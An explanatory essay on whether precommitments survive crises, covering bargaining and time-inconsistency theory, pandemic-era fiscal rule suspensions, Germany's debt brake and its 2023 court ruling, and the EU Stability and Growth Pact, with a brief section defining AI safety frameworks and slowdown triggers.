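# Whether precommitments survive the crisis pressures they were written for

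## What a precommitment is and how one can fail

A precommitment is a promise or rule that people adopt to bind their own later choices, because they expect to be tempted to choose differently. Parliaments cap their own future deficits, rival navies agree how many battleships each may build, and allies promise to fight for one another. Since 2023, several companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) have published conditions under which they would slow or stop their own work. The promiser sets the terms in calm conditions but has to honour them when a recession, an invasion or a competitor has made the promise harder to keep.

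The social theorist Jon Elster made a scene from Homer the standard picture of precommitment. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors onto the rocks, so he stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. When the song begins, he struggles to get free, but the ropes hold. He does not trust his own resolve, so he removes the option of giving in beforehand. Governments and companies can rarely do this, since whoever adopted a rule by a vote can usually repeal it by another vote. Most of the theory concerns what else might bind them to their rules.

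### Why people bind themselves

People also bind themselves to influence what someone else does. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose a seller knows that a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who claims to have a $16,000 limit. The seller has no reason to believe the claim. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Buying at $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to them. They would walk away at that price, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

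The bet works only if the seller can't reach the third party. As Schelling pointed out, the seller could otherwise offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and the haggling would start again. The third party is an enforcer, meaning a body other than the promiser that can penalize a broken promise. An enforcer who will waive the penalty for a payment is of little use. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he reached the idea of binding oneself in graduate school, saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations, and later applied it to self-management, the problem Ulysses faced.

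Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed that even a government that wants the best for its citizens, understands the economy and never changes its goals has trouble keeping its word. They called this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that is best when the government makes it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Suppose it would be better if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, so the government announces that it will never pay for dams there. Once the houses stand, though, protecting them is worth the money. People can see this in advance, so they build, and the army engineers then build the dams. Patents raise the same problem. The promise of a monopoly encourages inventors, but once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it.

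In each case, people act before the government chooses, based on what they expect it to do. When the government does choose, it no longer considers how the promise affects their behaviour, because they have already acted.

The best-known application is inflation. A worked version appears in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper to the pair's Nobel prize. Unemployment *u* depends on how far inflation π departs from the inflation πᵉ that people expected when they agreed their wages:

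u = u* − α(π − πᵉ)

Here u* is the unemployment rate when inflation matches expectations, and α measures how much unexpected inflation changes unemployment. The government wants unemployment below u*, at ku* with k < 1, and puts weight γ on avoiding inflation. Its loss is ½(u − ku*)² + ½γπ².

Suppose, with invented numbers, that u* is 5%, the government's target is 4%, α is 1 and γ is 0.5. If the government promises zero inflation, people believe it and it keeps its word, unemployment is 5% and the loss is 0.5. But the government is tempted to break a promise that people believe, because inflation of about 0.67% would cut unemployment to 4.33% and the loss to 0.17, the lowest it can reach. Wage-setters anticipate this and write inflation into their contracts until a further surprise would no longer benefit the government, which happens at an inflation rate of α(1 − k)u*/γ, here 2%. Unemployment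 is then back at 5% despite the higher inflation, and the loss is 1.5, three times what it would be under a binding promise.

The Academy distinguishes time inconsistency from cases in which preferences themselves change over time, and the distinction matters for judging broken promises. Ulysses is glad of the ropes once he is past the island. But a government that breaks a time-inconsistent promise may have made the right choice for that day, and the damage is to what people expect of it from then on.

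### When a promise holds

A promiser keeps a promise when the gain from breaking it is smaller than the loss. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, stated this formally for a government with a fixed exchange rate, which devalues once the loss from holding the rate exceeds the loss from changing it by more than a fixed political cost. A promiser can therefore make a promise more or less binding by changing how much would be lost by breaking it. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, observed that breaking a stronger commitment brings a larger loss, and that this is a key reason why policymakers hold back from making one.

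A physical obstacle can make a precommitment hard to break, as when a general burns the bridge behind his own army. More often, the deterrent is how other people would react. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, called this an audience cost: voters turn a government out, investors move their money, wage-setters stop believing it. Lohmann compared a man who asks a woman over dinner how she would feel about marrying him with a couple who say yes in church before their relatives. After the dinner, the two can disagree about whether anyone promised anything. For Schelling, many agreements hold because the prospect of future deals is worth more than the momentary gain from cheating. But a promiser can stake a reputation only where others can see both the promise and the breach.

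A hypothetical government has promised to cap its deficit, and breaking the cap would cost it the equivalent of 1% of GDP, a year's national output. In an ordinary year, breaking the cap to spend more before an election would gain it only 0.5%, so it keeps the cap. In a severe shock, keeping the cap means cutting spending while the economy collapses, which loses 4% of GDP compared with breaking it. The gain from breaking the cap is now larger than the cost, so the government breaks it.

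Raising the penalty from 1% to 5% of GDP would make the cap hold in the shock as well, but the country would then lose 4% of GDP to keep to a rule whose drafters hadn't considered such a year. With the 1% penalty, it breaks the cap and loses 1%.

Breaking a promise is not always a mistake. The useful test is whether the people who made it would have wanted an exception if someone had described the circumstances to them beforehand. They would presumably have allowed one for the 4% shock but not for the election spending, which the cap was meant to prevent. But a promiser under pressure has a strong incentive to describe a 0.5% case as a 4% one.

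### Rules with an escape clause

The obvious fix is an escape clause, a provision that lets the promiser set a rule aside in named circumstances. In the example, a breach might cost 5% of GDP in ordinary times and nothing in a declared emergency.

Lohmann had made the theoretical case in 1992, using central banks as the example. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and keeps the power to dismiss or override the banker, subject to a penalty. In most years overriding isn't worth the penalty, and the banker sets policy alone. In an extreme shock the banker anticipates the override and gives way just enough to leave the government indifferent between overriding and not. With the figures above, the banker would loosen policy until an override was worth no more than 1% of GDP. The government gets most of the relief it needs without incurring the penalty.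 No one has to list the emergencies in advance, because the government would only override the banker in a shock large enough to justify the penalty.

Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, noted that governments, like the parties to private contracts, can provide for only a limited number of contingencies, so they will regret even a good rule in some circumstances. They also modelled a government that can commit now or wait. In their numerical example, a permanent rule beats permanent discretion, but in about 30% of possible years the government does better to delay committing because it can still commit later. Greater uncertainty lengthens the wait. By the same logic, governments are slow to drop a rule that already binds them.

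Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, favoured a simple rule that outsiders can verify, combined with discretion for rare shocks that no one has had time to learn how to handle. Whether this works depends a good deal on who is watching. Lohmann argued that a mass electorate can punish severely but cannot follow complicated excuses, while a small expert audience has less power to punish but can tell a good excuse from a bad one. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, regularly missed its published targets for money growth, explained each miss to specialists, and kept its reputation. Lohmann called the wider principle *Sollbruchstelle*, an engineering term for the part of a machine designed to break first so that the rest survives.

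An escape clause can itself cause a precommitment to fail. Schelling warned that any visible loophole weakens a threat, because both sides will want to find that the limit has not quite been crossed. In Obstfeld's model, the expectation of a devaluation can help cause one. The government's gain from devaluing is proportional to (e + k + s)², where *e* is the devaluation that wage-setters expect, *k* is the standing shortfall of employment below the government's target and *s* is the size of the shock. Suppose *k*, *s* and the constant of proportion are all 1, and devaluing has a political cost of 5. If nobody expects a devaluation, the gain is 4 and the government keeps the exchange rate. If people expect a devaluation of 1, wages rise in advance, the gain becomes 9 and the government devalues, even though the shock and the political cost are the same. An escape clause can therefore make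 a rule more humane, but it can also add to the doubts that cause the rule to be abandoned, and Obstfeld found that some of the resulting outcomes are far worse than a permanently fixed exchange rate.

### Four outcomes

A promise under pressure can end in one of four ways. The examples below are invented, and all concern a town that has capped its yearly borrowing at 3% of revenue and then suffers a flood.

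| Outcome | What the promiser did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Held | Kept the promise | The council cuts other spending and borrows 3%. |
| Suspended | Set the promise aside under its own terms | The council invokes the cap's disaster clause and borrows 8% for two years. |
| Amended | Rewrote the promise before or while it bound | The council votes to raise the cap to 8%, then borrows 8%. |
| Abandoned | Broke the promise or left it | The council borrows 8% in defiance of the cap. |

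Amending a precommitment can be a way to evade it. A council that raises its cap the week before the budget never formally breaks it, and may avoid most of the disapproval that breaking it would bring. Schelling remarked that anyone retreating from a commitment needs an excuse, preferably a reinterpretation of the original that the other side will accept. Some amendments are honest repairs to a badly drafted rule, so the timing and direction of the change matter more than whether it is called an amendment.

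Suspending a rule under its own terms counts as survival only if the rule comes back. A town that invokes its disaster clause and is still borrowing 8% ten years later has abandoned its cap, even if its bylaws still call this a suspension. A good escape clause therefore includes an exit condition, a stated test or date that ends the suspension and restores the rule. The exit condition is itself a promise, and when it falls due the promiser must again choose whether to keep it. Resuming the cap means cuts, so extending the suspension for another year is tempting. The many governments that suspended their deficit rules in the 2020 pandemic faced that choice once the emergency had passed. A rule that returns in weaker form should be described as suspended, then amended.

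### The terms for AI

A promise to "pause training" is ambiguous because companies build large AI models in two main stages. In pretraining, engineers feed the model enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust its billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. A large run can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores the attempts, and further adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A company can repeat this second stage many times on the same pretrained model, and new abilities can appear at either stage. The promise might forbid only new pretraining runs, or it might also forbid reinforcement learning on existing models.

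A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which safeguards it requires as its models become more dangerous. Most are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt, such as being able to guide a person without expert training through making a biological weapon. A trigger is a stated condition that, once met, requires a promised action. A slowdown trigger is a capability threshold or an event, such as a serious accident, that by prior agreement requires developers to slow or pause AI development.

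Schelling advised attaching commitments to visible deeds, even if that makes them somewhat arbitrary. Capability thresholds fit this advice poorly. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company is running, but deciding whether its newest model has crossed a threshold takes test results and judgement, and the company that made the promise usually runs the tests. As its rivals progress, the company has more to gain from finding that the threshold is still some way off.

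## National fiscal rules in the 2020 pandemic, and Germany's debt brake

Governments publish their deficits, so outsiders can check a promise about a deficit much more easily than a promise about what an AI model can do. In 2020 the pandemic hit more than a hundred governments that had promised to limit their deficits. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have since measured how far these governments strayed from their limits and how quickly they returned to them.

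### Fiscal rules and their escape clauses

A fiscal rule is a lasting numerical limit on a government budget total. A debt rule limits what the government owes, a budget balance rule limits the yearly deficit, and an expenditure rule limits spending or its growth. Most limits are percentages of GDP, and many countries combine two or three of them. By the end of 2024, 122 economies had at least one fiscal rule, according to *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025).

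Governments adopt these limits because they expect to borrow too much without them. Eyraud, Debrun and colleagues (2018) gave two main reasons for this in *Second-Generation Fiscal Rules*. Interest groups press for programmes that benefit their own members while taxpayers as a whole share the bill, and politicians who face re-election would rather spend now and leave the cuts to whoever governs later.

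Early fiscal rules made little provision for disasters, but many governments added escape clauses after the global financial crisis of 2008–09. When the pandemic arrived, Gbohoui and Medas set out what a sound clause should contain in *Fiscal Rules, Escape Clauses, and Large Shocks*. The clause should list the events that justify its use, which should be outside the government's control and have a numerical test where possible. It should also name who may invoke it, preferably with parliament's approval, and set a timetable for returning to the limit. An independent body should check that the government is using the clause properly, and the extra borrowing should not exceed what the crisis requires.

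Escape clauses vary a good deal. In Azerbaijan the president can activate the clause by issuing a decree that gives reasons, while in Grenada and Mongolia the government invokes it and parliament has to approve. The weakest part is usually the exit condition. Many clauses set no duration, and governments often have no duty to publish a plan for getting back under the fiscal limit. Among clauses that do set a duration, Alonso and colleagues found that the average rose from 1 year in 2000 to 1.7 years in 2024. About 40% of countries with rules now have a correction mechanism, which prescribes steps the government must take after exceeding a limit, up from 4% in 2000.

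### Compliance in ordinary years

Governments often miss their own fiscal limits in ordinary times. Eyraud and colleagues reported that European countries complied with their national rules about half the time between 1995 and 2015, excluding cases covered by escape clauses. Worldwide, compliance with budget balance rules was also close to 50% over three decades, though that figure is not adjusted for escape clauses.

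A more recent paper, *Fiscal Guardrails against High Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* (Acalin, Alonso and colleagues, 2025), puts average compliance slightly higher, at about 60%. Compliance varies by type of rule. From 2009 to 2019, Alonso and colleagues found, around 20% of advanced economies exceeded their deficit limits, but about 60% broke their debt rules. A finance minister can change this year's deficit, but the debt also depends on decades of earlier budgets, interest rates and growth.

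All these figures depend on what counts as a breach. Some limits bind only at a future date, so a government above the limit today may be within the law. Others leave out public investment or certain state bodies. Alonso and colleagues therefore compared three measures: the gap between the outcome and the limit, that gap with suspended years counted as compliant, and the assessments of national authorities and IMF country teams. The three give largely similar results once the pandemic suspensions are taken into account, although compliance with debt rules looks higher on the third.

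A rule that governments often break may still restrain them, since they might have borrowed even more without it. This is hard to test because countries that already dislike deficits are more likely to adopt rules. Eyraud and colleagues described a study of 142 countries from 1985 to 2015 that tried to correct for this. It found no statistically significant effect of adopting a rule on the average deficit. Design seemed to matter, though. Moving from a weak rule to a strong one (from the first to the third quartile of an IMF index) was associated with a budget balance 0.6% of GDP better.

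Another study they described, covering 49 countries, found that governments above their deficit ceiling tended to cut their deficits towards it over time, while those below it moved towards it by borrowing more. The ceiling, which legislators meant as an outer limit, had become a target, leaving governments less room to borrow in a crisis.

### What governments did in 2020

Davoodi, Elger and colleagues (2022) compiled the fiscal rules of more than 100 countries from 1985 to 2021 in *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, an earlier edition of the study by Alonso and colleagues. They included only limits that covered at least the central government and were meant to bind for at least three years. They recorded what each rule required on paper, whether or not governments obeyed it. For about 90 countries, they subtracted the limit from the actual deficit or debt, both as percentages of GDP. A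 country with a 3% deficit limit and a 7% deficit has a deviation of 4 points. A positive deviation does not prove that a government broke its rule, because it may have invoked an escape clause.

Kamel (2022), in *Debt and deficits forced 40% of global economies to suspend fiscal rules*, reported the IMF's finding that about 40% of economies with fiscal rules had activated escape clauses since the pandemic began, against 5% in the global financial crisis. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that governments had become less committed, because more of them could lawfully suspend their rules in 2020. Few rules had escape clauses in 2008, and Davoodi and colleagues noted that nearly 30% of countries with national rules modified or suspended them between 2008 and 2010 anyway, many without any plan to return to them.

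By 2020, two-thirds of countries with fiscal rules had an escape clause, but some of the clauses did not fit the emergency. Poland's covered war and natural disaster but not epidemics, so the government suspended its spending rule and then added epidemics to the clause. Haubrich and Ritter's point that the writers of a rule can foresee only a few contingencies applies to escape clauses too. Peru's government had a usable clause but instead suspended the rule by decree for two years. According to Gbohoui and Medas, the clause would have set conditions on the return to the rule. Davoodi and colleagues recorded the government's own explanation, that the crisis needed more flexibility than the clause allowed, and both accounts may be true.

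Some of the later histories, which Davoodi and colleagues and Alonso and colleagues traced, show how differently these departures ended.

| Country or group | What it did in the pandemic | What followed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Invoked its escape clause in March 2020 | Adopted a new set of rules in October 2021 | Suspended, then amended |
| Panama | Changed the law to allow a larger deficit than the escape clause permitted | Set a tighter deficit target for 2025 onwards, but still had an active escape clause in 2024 | Amended |
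| Eastern Caribbean Currency Union | Had no union-wide escape clause, so postponed its debt target by five years, to 2035 | Kept the target itself, at 60% of GDP | Amended |
| West African Economic and Monetary Union | Suspended its limits in April 2020 without a return date | The agreement containing them expired, and members have not formally reinstated it | In effect abandoned |

### How far they strayed and how they came back

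About 90% of countries with a deficit limit exceeded it in 2020, by a median of 4% of GDP. Alonso and colleagues, using a larger and revised dataset, later put the share at over 80%. Governments exceeded their deficit limits about half the time between 2004 and 2021, so the pandemic added perhaps 30 to 40 percentage points to the usual share.

More than half of the countries with a debt limit were above it in 2020, but 44 out of 81 had already been above it just before the pandemic. Among countries over their limits, the median excess was 50% of GDP in advanced economies and 26% in emerging and developing economies.

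To estimate how quickly governments return, Davoodi and colleagues compared each year's deviation with the one before. For countries above their deficit limit, about 55% of the gap carried over from one year to the next, so a typical gap of 1.9 points would shrink to 1.0 after one year, 0.6 after two and 0.3 after three. The gap is measured from the country's own average deviation, not from the limit, so a government that usually runs 2 points over its ceiling would, on this estimate, return to 2 points over.

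Debt returns very slowly. About 90% of a debt gap carries over each year, so roughly a third would remain after a decade. The 2025 update gives similar results, though deficits adjust slightly more slowly, over four to five years.

The suspensions also outlasted the emergency. Alonso and colleagues counted 52 active escape clauses in 2020, 48 in 2021, 38 in 2022, 36 in 2023 and 10 in 2024, compared with a yearly average of 1.6 between 2010 and 2019. Part of the delay came from the European Union, which suspended its own rules for all members from 2020 to 2023. In January 2022, the *European Fiscal Monitor* (2022), a bulletin from the Network of EU IFIs, Europe's independent budget watchdogs, reported that most member states with a national clause had extended it through that year. Many of those countries had already regained their pre-pandemic output in 2021. New shocks, above all the war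 in Ukraine, gave governments reasons to extend again. Acalin and colleagues concluded that when clauses set no time limit, governments often extended suspensions for three or four years after the severe shock had passed.

After the escape clauses expired, many countries still ran deficits above their limits. In 2024, about 40% of advanced economies and 60% of emerging and developing ones did so, by a median of 2.0 to 2.5 percentage points. The IMF expected about half of these countries to stay over their limits until at least 2027.

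Many governments changed their fiscal rules instead of adjusting their budgets to comply. Alonso and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the countries with rules made at least one change between 2020 and 2024, and nearly half the sample loosened their targets. Some of these changes were sensible. Poland needed a clause that covered epidemics, and a debt target from 2015 may be pointless for a country whose debt has since risen by 20% of GDP. But compliance often did not improve after the revisions. If governments had merely been replacing unrealistic limits with realistic ones, one would expect it to have improved.

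Davoodi and colleagues found that the cost of insuring a government's debt against default typically rose for three or four years after it first exceeded its deficit limit, by about 1 percentage point in all. Lenders do seem to respond to a breach, but growth usually fell at the same time, which would worry them with or without a rule. Better evidence comes from six countries, including Costa Rica, Cyprus and Poland, whose rules prescribe corrective steps in advance. Their borrowing costs relative to safe debt fell by about 0.75 percentage points within a year, compared with a weighted combination of similar countries without such provisions.

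Davoodi and colleagues found that in 2020, governments that had stayed closer to their deficit limits increased their deficits by more, even after controlling for debt levels and the depth of the recession. The pattern was similar in 2009 but not statistically significant. If past compliance gave governments more room to respond, they have good reason to follow a rule in ordinary years even when they expect to suspend it in a disaster.

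Few of these rules have an enforcer that can do more than criticise. Fewer than half of the countries with rules have a fiscal council, an independent body that checks the government's forecasts and reports on compliance. The IMF's *Fiscal Rules Foster Stability as Spending Pressures Grow* (2025) reported that countries with more independent councils tend to run smaller deficits and comply better, though this may be partly because careful governments are more willing to tolerate independent critics. Germany's enforcement is stronger because its limit is in the constitution and a court can strike down a budget that breaks it.

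### Germany's debt brake

German legislators wrote the debt brake (*Schuldenbremse*) into the constitution in 2009. It limits the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35% of GDP, roughly €15 billion a year, and originally barred the sixteen states from running any structural deficit. A structural deficit leaves out the effects of the business cycle, so the government may borrow more in a recession, when tax revenue falls. Changing the rule requires a two-thirds majority in both the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and the Bundesrat, which represents the states.

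The debt brake's escape clause covers natural disasters and other unusual emergencies that are beyond the state's control and seriously damage its finances. A majority of all members of the Bundestag, not just of those voting, can then lift the limit. They must also adopt a plan to repay the extra borrowing "within a reasonable time frame" (quoted in Gbohoui and Medas), a period the constitution does not define.

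The Bundestag lifted the limit for 2020 and again for 2021 and 2022. Few people disputed the first suspension. The repayment plan required by the clause proved easy to change. Legislators had first scheduled repayments to begin in 2023, but in 2022 they adopted a single plan for the emergency debts, running from 2028 to 2058.

A new coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats took office in December 2021. The Greens wanted a large programme of climate investment, and the Free Democrats insisted on restoring the debt brake and not raising taxes. To fund the investment, the coalition used €60 billion of pandemic borrowing authority that the previous government had obtained for 2021 but not used. Squire Patton Boggs' *2021 €60 Billion Budget for Climate and Transformation Fund Declared Unconstitutional* (2023) explained that parliament transferred this authority to a climate fund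 through a supplementary budget for 2021, which it adopted in 2022.

The government counted the whole €60 billion as borrowing for 2021, when the debt brake was suspended. The fund could then borrow and spend the money over several years after the brake returned, without any of it counting against the limits for those years. In effect, the coalition used the 2021 emergency to fund ordinary policy in later years.

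### What the court enforced

Members of the Bundestag from the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party challenged the budget in the Federal Constitutional Court and asked for an injunction to restrict use of the money until the court ruled. According to the court's *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void*, it refused the injunction in November 2022. The government could therefore keep planning around the fund until the final ruling, 21 months after the act became law.

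On 15 November 2023 the judges declared the whole act void on three grounds, each sufficient on its own. First, the government had not adequately explained how the climate spending answered the emergency that justified the borrowing. Second, it had separated the year of the emergency from the years of the spending. The judges held that emergency borrowing authority may in principle be used only in the budget year for which parliament approved it (English translation in Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations, 2025). Third, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 November 2023* (2023) requires parliament to adopt a supplementary budget by the end of the year it concerns, and parliament had passed this one the following year.

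The judges left legislators considerable freedom to decide whether an emergency exists and how to respond to it. That freedom narrows as the original event recedes, because the government must then explain more fully why it still needs emergency borrowing. This addresses the risk that a government will exaggerate a shock to escape its commitment. The court could ask which year the money was for and how the government had justified it in writing, which are questions courts handle well, without having to judge how bad the pandemic had been.

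The ruling took effect at once. Its operative text, printed in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2023), has the force of law. The climate fund shrank by €60 billion, and the court told legislators to find other ways to pay for any obligations the fund could no longer meet, in a passage quoted in Newsquawk's *German Constitutional court rules that the transfer of unused pandemic debt* (2023). The finance ministry froze new spending commitments. Lawyers writing for Conventus Law warned semiconductor companies, hydrogen producers and other recipients that their subsidies were now in doubt.

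Another special fund, which had been paying to hold down energy prices, depended on the same kind of carried-over authority. In December 2023 the Bundestag used the escape clause again, declaring that 2023 had also been an emergency and approving about €45 billion of extra borrowing to regularise what the government had already spent. *Exceptional emergency situation also in 2023*, published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, argued for returning to the debt brake on the ground that moderate debt creates the means to deal with the next crisis.

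The limit applied again in 2024. The government closed a gap of about €17 billion partly by ending subsidies for electric cars early and cutting a tax break on farmers' diesel, and farmers drove thousands of tractors to Berlin in protest. *Gestiegene finanzpolitische Unsicherheit* (2024), an article in the journal *Wirtschaftsdienst*, traced the budget crisis to an attempt to borrow beyond the constitutional limits. Without the court's ruling, the coalition would probably have met the limit only formally in 2024, while borrowing through the fund outside it.

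### What the court could not enforce

The court could not make the governing parties agree on how to stay within the limit. In autumn 2024 Chancellor Olaf Scholz wanted another emergency suspension, largely to pay for support to Ukraine. Christian Lindner, his finance minister and the leader of the Free Democrats, refused. Scholz dismissed Lindner on 6 November and the coalition collapsed. The dispute had other causes, including a weak economy and poor polling, but the two men split over the debt brake.

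The Christian Democrats and their allies, who had brought the case and campaigned on keeping the debt brake, won the election of February 2025. Within about ten days their leader, Friedrich Merz, agreed with the Social Democrats to loosen the brake. American support for European defence had come to look unreliable, and Merz said Germany had to rearm quickly. In the incoming Bundestag, the far-right Alternative for Germany and the Left party would together hold more than a third of the seats, enough to block an amendment, so Merz put the amendment to the outgoing Bundestag. Members of the opposing parties asked the Constitutional Court to stop the session, but it declined because the old parliament keeps its full powers until the new one meets. The Bundestag passed the amendment on 18 March 2025 and the Bundesrat three days later.

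The amendment made three changes:

- Spending on defence, and on related items such as civil protection, the intelligence services and aid to countries under illegal attack, counts against the limit only up to 1% of GDP. Borrowing for anything above that is unlimited.
- A special fund may borrow up to €500 billion over twelve years for infrastructure and climate protection, outside the limit.
- The states may together run a structural deficit of 0.35% of GDP.

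Germany suspended the debt brake from 2020 to 2023, kept to it in 2024 and amended it in 2025. The defence exemption can fairly be called an honest repair. The drafters of 2009 had not planned for a land war in Europe and doubts about American protection, and many would presumably have allowed for both if they had. The case for the infrastructure fund is weaker, because worn-out bridges and railways are a foreseeable result of years of low investment, and paying for them requires the kind of choice between taxes, cuts and borrowing that the debt brake was supposed to force.

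The two-thirds requirement still made the change difficult. Merz needed the Greens' votes, and they secured €100 billion of the infrastructure money for the climate fund, more than the court had removed from it sixteen months earlier. He also had to publicly reverse a campaign promise. These obstacles work like the fixed political cost of devaluation in Obstfeld's model. They deterred successive governments from amending the rule through the pandemic and the energy crisis, but not once rearmament became urgent enough.

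The 0.35% limit still applies to ordinary federal spending in 2026, but it now covers a small part of federal borrowing. The budget the Bundestag passed for the year planned about €98 billion of new borrowing, or more than €180 billion including the special funds. The limit alone, before the allowance for a weak economy, would permit about €15 billion. The court can still strike down a budget that misuses the exemptions, for example by relabelling ordinary spending as defence, but it cannot restore a limit that two-thirds of legislators have lawfully removed.

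### Switzerland's rule, and the countries that never reached their limits

Switzerland's debt brake is older than Germany's. Some 85% of voters approved it in a 2001 referendum, and it has applied since 2003. It caps federal spending at the level of revenue, adjusted for the business cycle. In an emergency, a majority of all members in both chambers of parliament can approve extraordinary spending above the cap. As Gbohoui and Medas describe, the resulting deficits accumulate in an amortisation account, which the government must bring to zero over the next six years by running structural surpluses.

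The Swiss rule differs usefully from the German clause because parliament does not switch it off. During the pandemic, the cap on ordinary spending stayed in force while emergency measures went through a separate account, so legislators never had to decide when to restore the rule. They also had a running total of what they owed. A Swiss government that wanted to fund an ordinary programme with emergency money would have had to enter it in an account that its successors must repay.

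The cap held, but in 2022 the Swiss parliament changed the law to extend the six-year deadline to 2035. By then the pandemic had left a shortfall of more than 20 billion francs, and clearing it on time would have taken surpluses of several billion francs a year from a federal budget of around 80 billion. The extension loosened the promise before it had begun to constrain the budget, but only modestly, because the debt stayed on the account and the new deadline is 23 years before Germany's repayment plan ends.

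Switzerland entered the pandemic with low public debt and needed less emergency borrowing than many of its neighbours, so its rule faced a milder test than rules elsewhere. Denmark and Estonia, the clearest cases of rules that held, also did not have to choose between their debt limits and supporting their economies. Both kept their debt below the limits throughout 2020 and 2021. Davoodi and colleagues attribute this to the room both countries had under their limits beforehand, which let them respond forcefully without exceeding them.

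## The European Stability and Growth Pact, suspended 2020 to 2023

Germany needed only two-thirds of its legislators to loosen the debt brake, but no national parliament can by itself repeal the budget promises that members of the European Union (EU) have made to one another. The Maastricht treaty of 1992 limited each member's yearly deficit to 3% of GDP and its debt to 60%, though it allows higher debt that is falling fast enough. The Stability and Growth Pact, which governments adopted in 1997 before launching the euro, added a timetable and penalties. Countries about to share a currency had a particular reason to want them, since one government's overborrowing could raise interest rates for the others or leave them to pay for a rescue.

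The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors national budgets and proposes action under the Pact, but the Council decides, by a vote of the member governments' finance ministers. The ministers have a conflict of interest because any of them may be the next to need leniency.

### The sanctions procedure and its failure in 2003

When a government exceeds the deficit limit, the Commission writes a report, and a committee of senior officials gives its opinion within two weeks. The Commission can then ask ministers to declare the deficit excessive and set a deadline for correcting it. If the government does too little, ministers can find that it has taken no effective action, then order specific measures, and finally, if it uses the euro, penalise it. The original penalty was an interest-free deposit of 0.2% of GDP plus a tenth of the excess over 3%, up to 0.5% of GDP, which the country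 would lose if it had still not complied after two years. A country with a 4% deficit would have had to deposit 0.3% of GDP.

Germany had pressed hardest for the Pact, but its deficit passed 3% in 2002, as did France's. *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* dates the Commission's report on Germany to November 2002 and its report on France to April 2003. Ministers gave both countries until 2004 to correct their deficits. By the autumn of 2003 neither was going to meet that deadline, so the Commission proposed giving them another year but ordering specific measures, the last step before penalties.

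The proposal needed two-thirds of the ministers' weighted votes, not counting the country concerned, so France and Germany could vote on each other's cases. On 25 November 2003 it fell short, and ministers passed a weaker text instead. According to Mondaq's *ECJ overturns Council suspension of deficit proceedings against Germany and France* (2004), the ministers used that text to welcome both governments' public commitment to bring their deficits below 3% of GDP in 2005, make some suggestions to each, and put the procedure on hold.

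The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the Court of Justice annulled the ministers' text. The court held that ministers could not set aside the treaty's rules, or rules they had imposed on themselves, in favour of an "alternative procedure", as Agence Europe's *Court cancels text suspending excessive deficit procedure against Germany and France* (2004) reported. But it ruled that the Commission's other complaint, that ministers had failed to order measures against Germany and France, was inadmissible, because ministers who vote a proposal down have taken no decision that a court could annul (*Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04*, 2004). Daniel Gros, who directed a Brussels think tank, told VOA that the council "has the last word" on fines.

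The ruling strengthened the Commission's position, but the next day the Commission put off any new recommendation until the autumn, as King reported in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits* (2004). In December it decided that no further steps were necessary. Germany's deficit did not fall below 3% of GDP until 2006.

EU governments rewrote the Pact in 2005. Under the original text, a recession could excuse a deficit above 3% of GDP more or less automatically if output fell by 2% in a year, and sometimes if it fell by as little as 0.75%. After the change, any fall in output could excuse one, as could a long period of very weak growth. Ministers could also allow two years for a correction instead of the usual one, and could extend the deadline after unexpected bad news. Some of these changes were sensible, because the original rules could force a government to cut spending in a slump, and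 the Commission's own president had called the Pact stupid in 2002. But governments loosened the rules after the euro's two largest economies had broken them.

### The general escape clause

In 2011, after the financial crisis, the EU passed a package of laws to tighten enforcement. For euro countries, a fine proposed by the Commission would now stand unless a qualified majority of ministers voted it down, although ministers could still decline to take the steps that had to come before a fine. The new system was first seriously tested in 2016, when Spain and Portugal had taken no effective action to correct their deficits. The Commission proposed fines of zero, and ministers accepted. No government has ever paid a fine for an excessive deficit.

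The same package added the general escape clause. The European Commission's *activation of the general escape clause of the Stability and Growth Pact* (2020) sets out its terms, which are short:

- The clause applies "in periods of severe economic downturn for the euro area or the Union".
- Governments may then depart temporarily from the budget path that the Pact requires of them, provided this does not endanger the sustainability of their finances in the medium term.
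- For governments already under the deficit procedure, ministers may adopt a revised path, on a recommendation from the Commission.

The Pact's procedures stay in force under the clause, so the Commission continues to assess budgets and write reports. The clause has no time limit, no numerical threshold for a severe downturn and no provision for ending it, all of which Gbohoui and Medas considered essential. In its rules for excusing a single country, the Pact does describe a severe downturn as a year of falling output or a prolonged loss of output.

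### From activation to an exit condition

On 13 March 2020 the Commission published a scenario in which the EU economy would shrink by 1% that year. By 20 March it thought the fall could match that of 2009. It was already applying a narrower provision for unusual events, which leaves the cost of specific emergency measures out of the assessment, but judged this too limited for the expected downturn. It asked ministers to agree that the conditions were met for the general escape clause, which had not been used since it was introduced in 2011.

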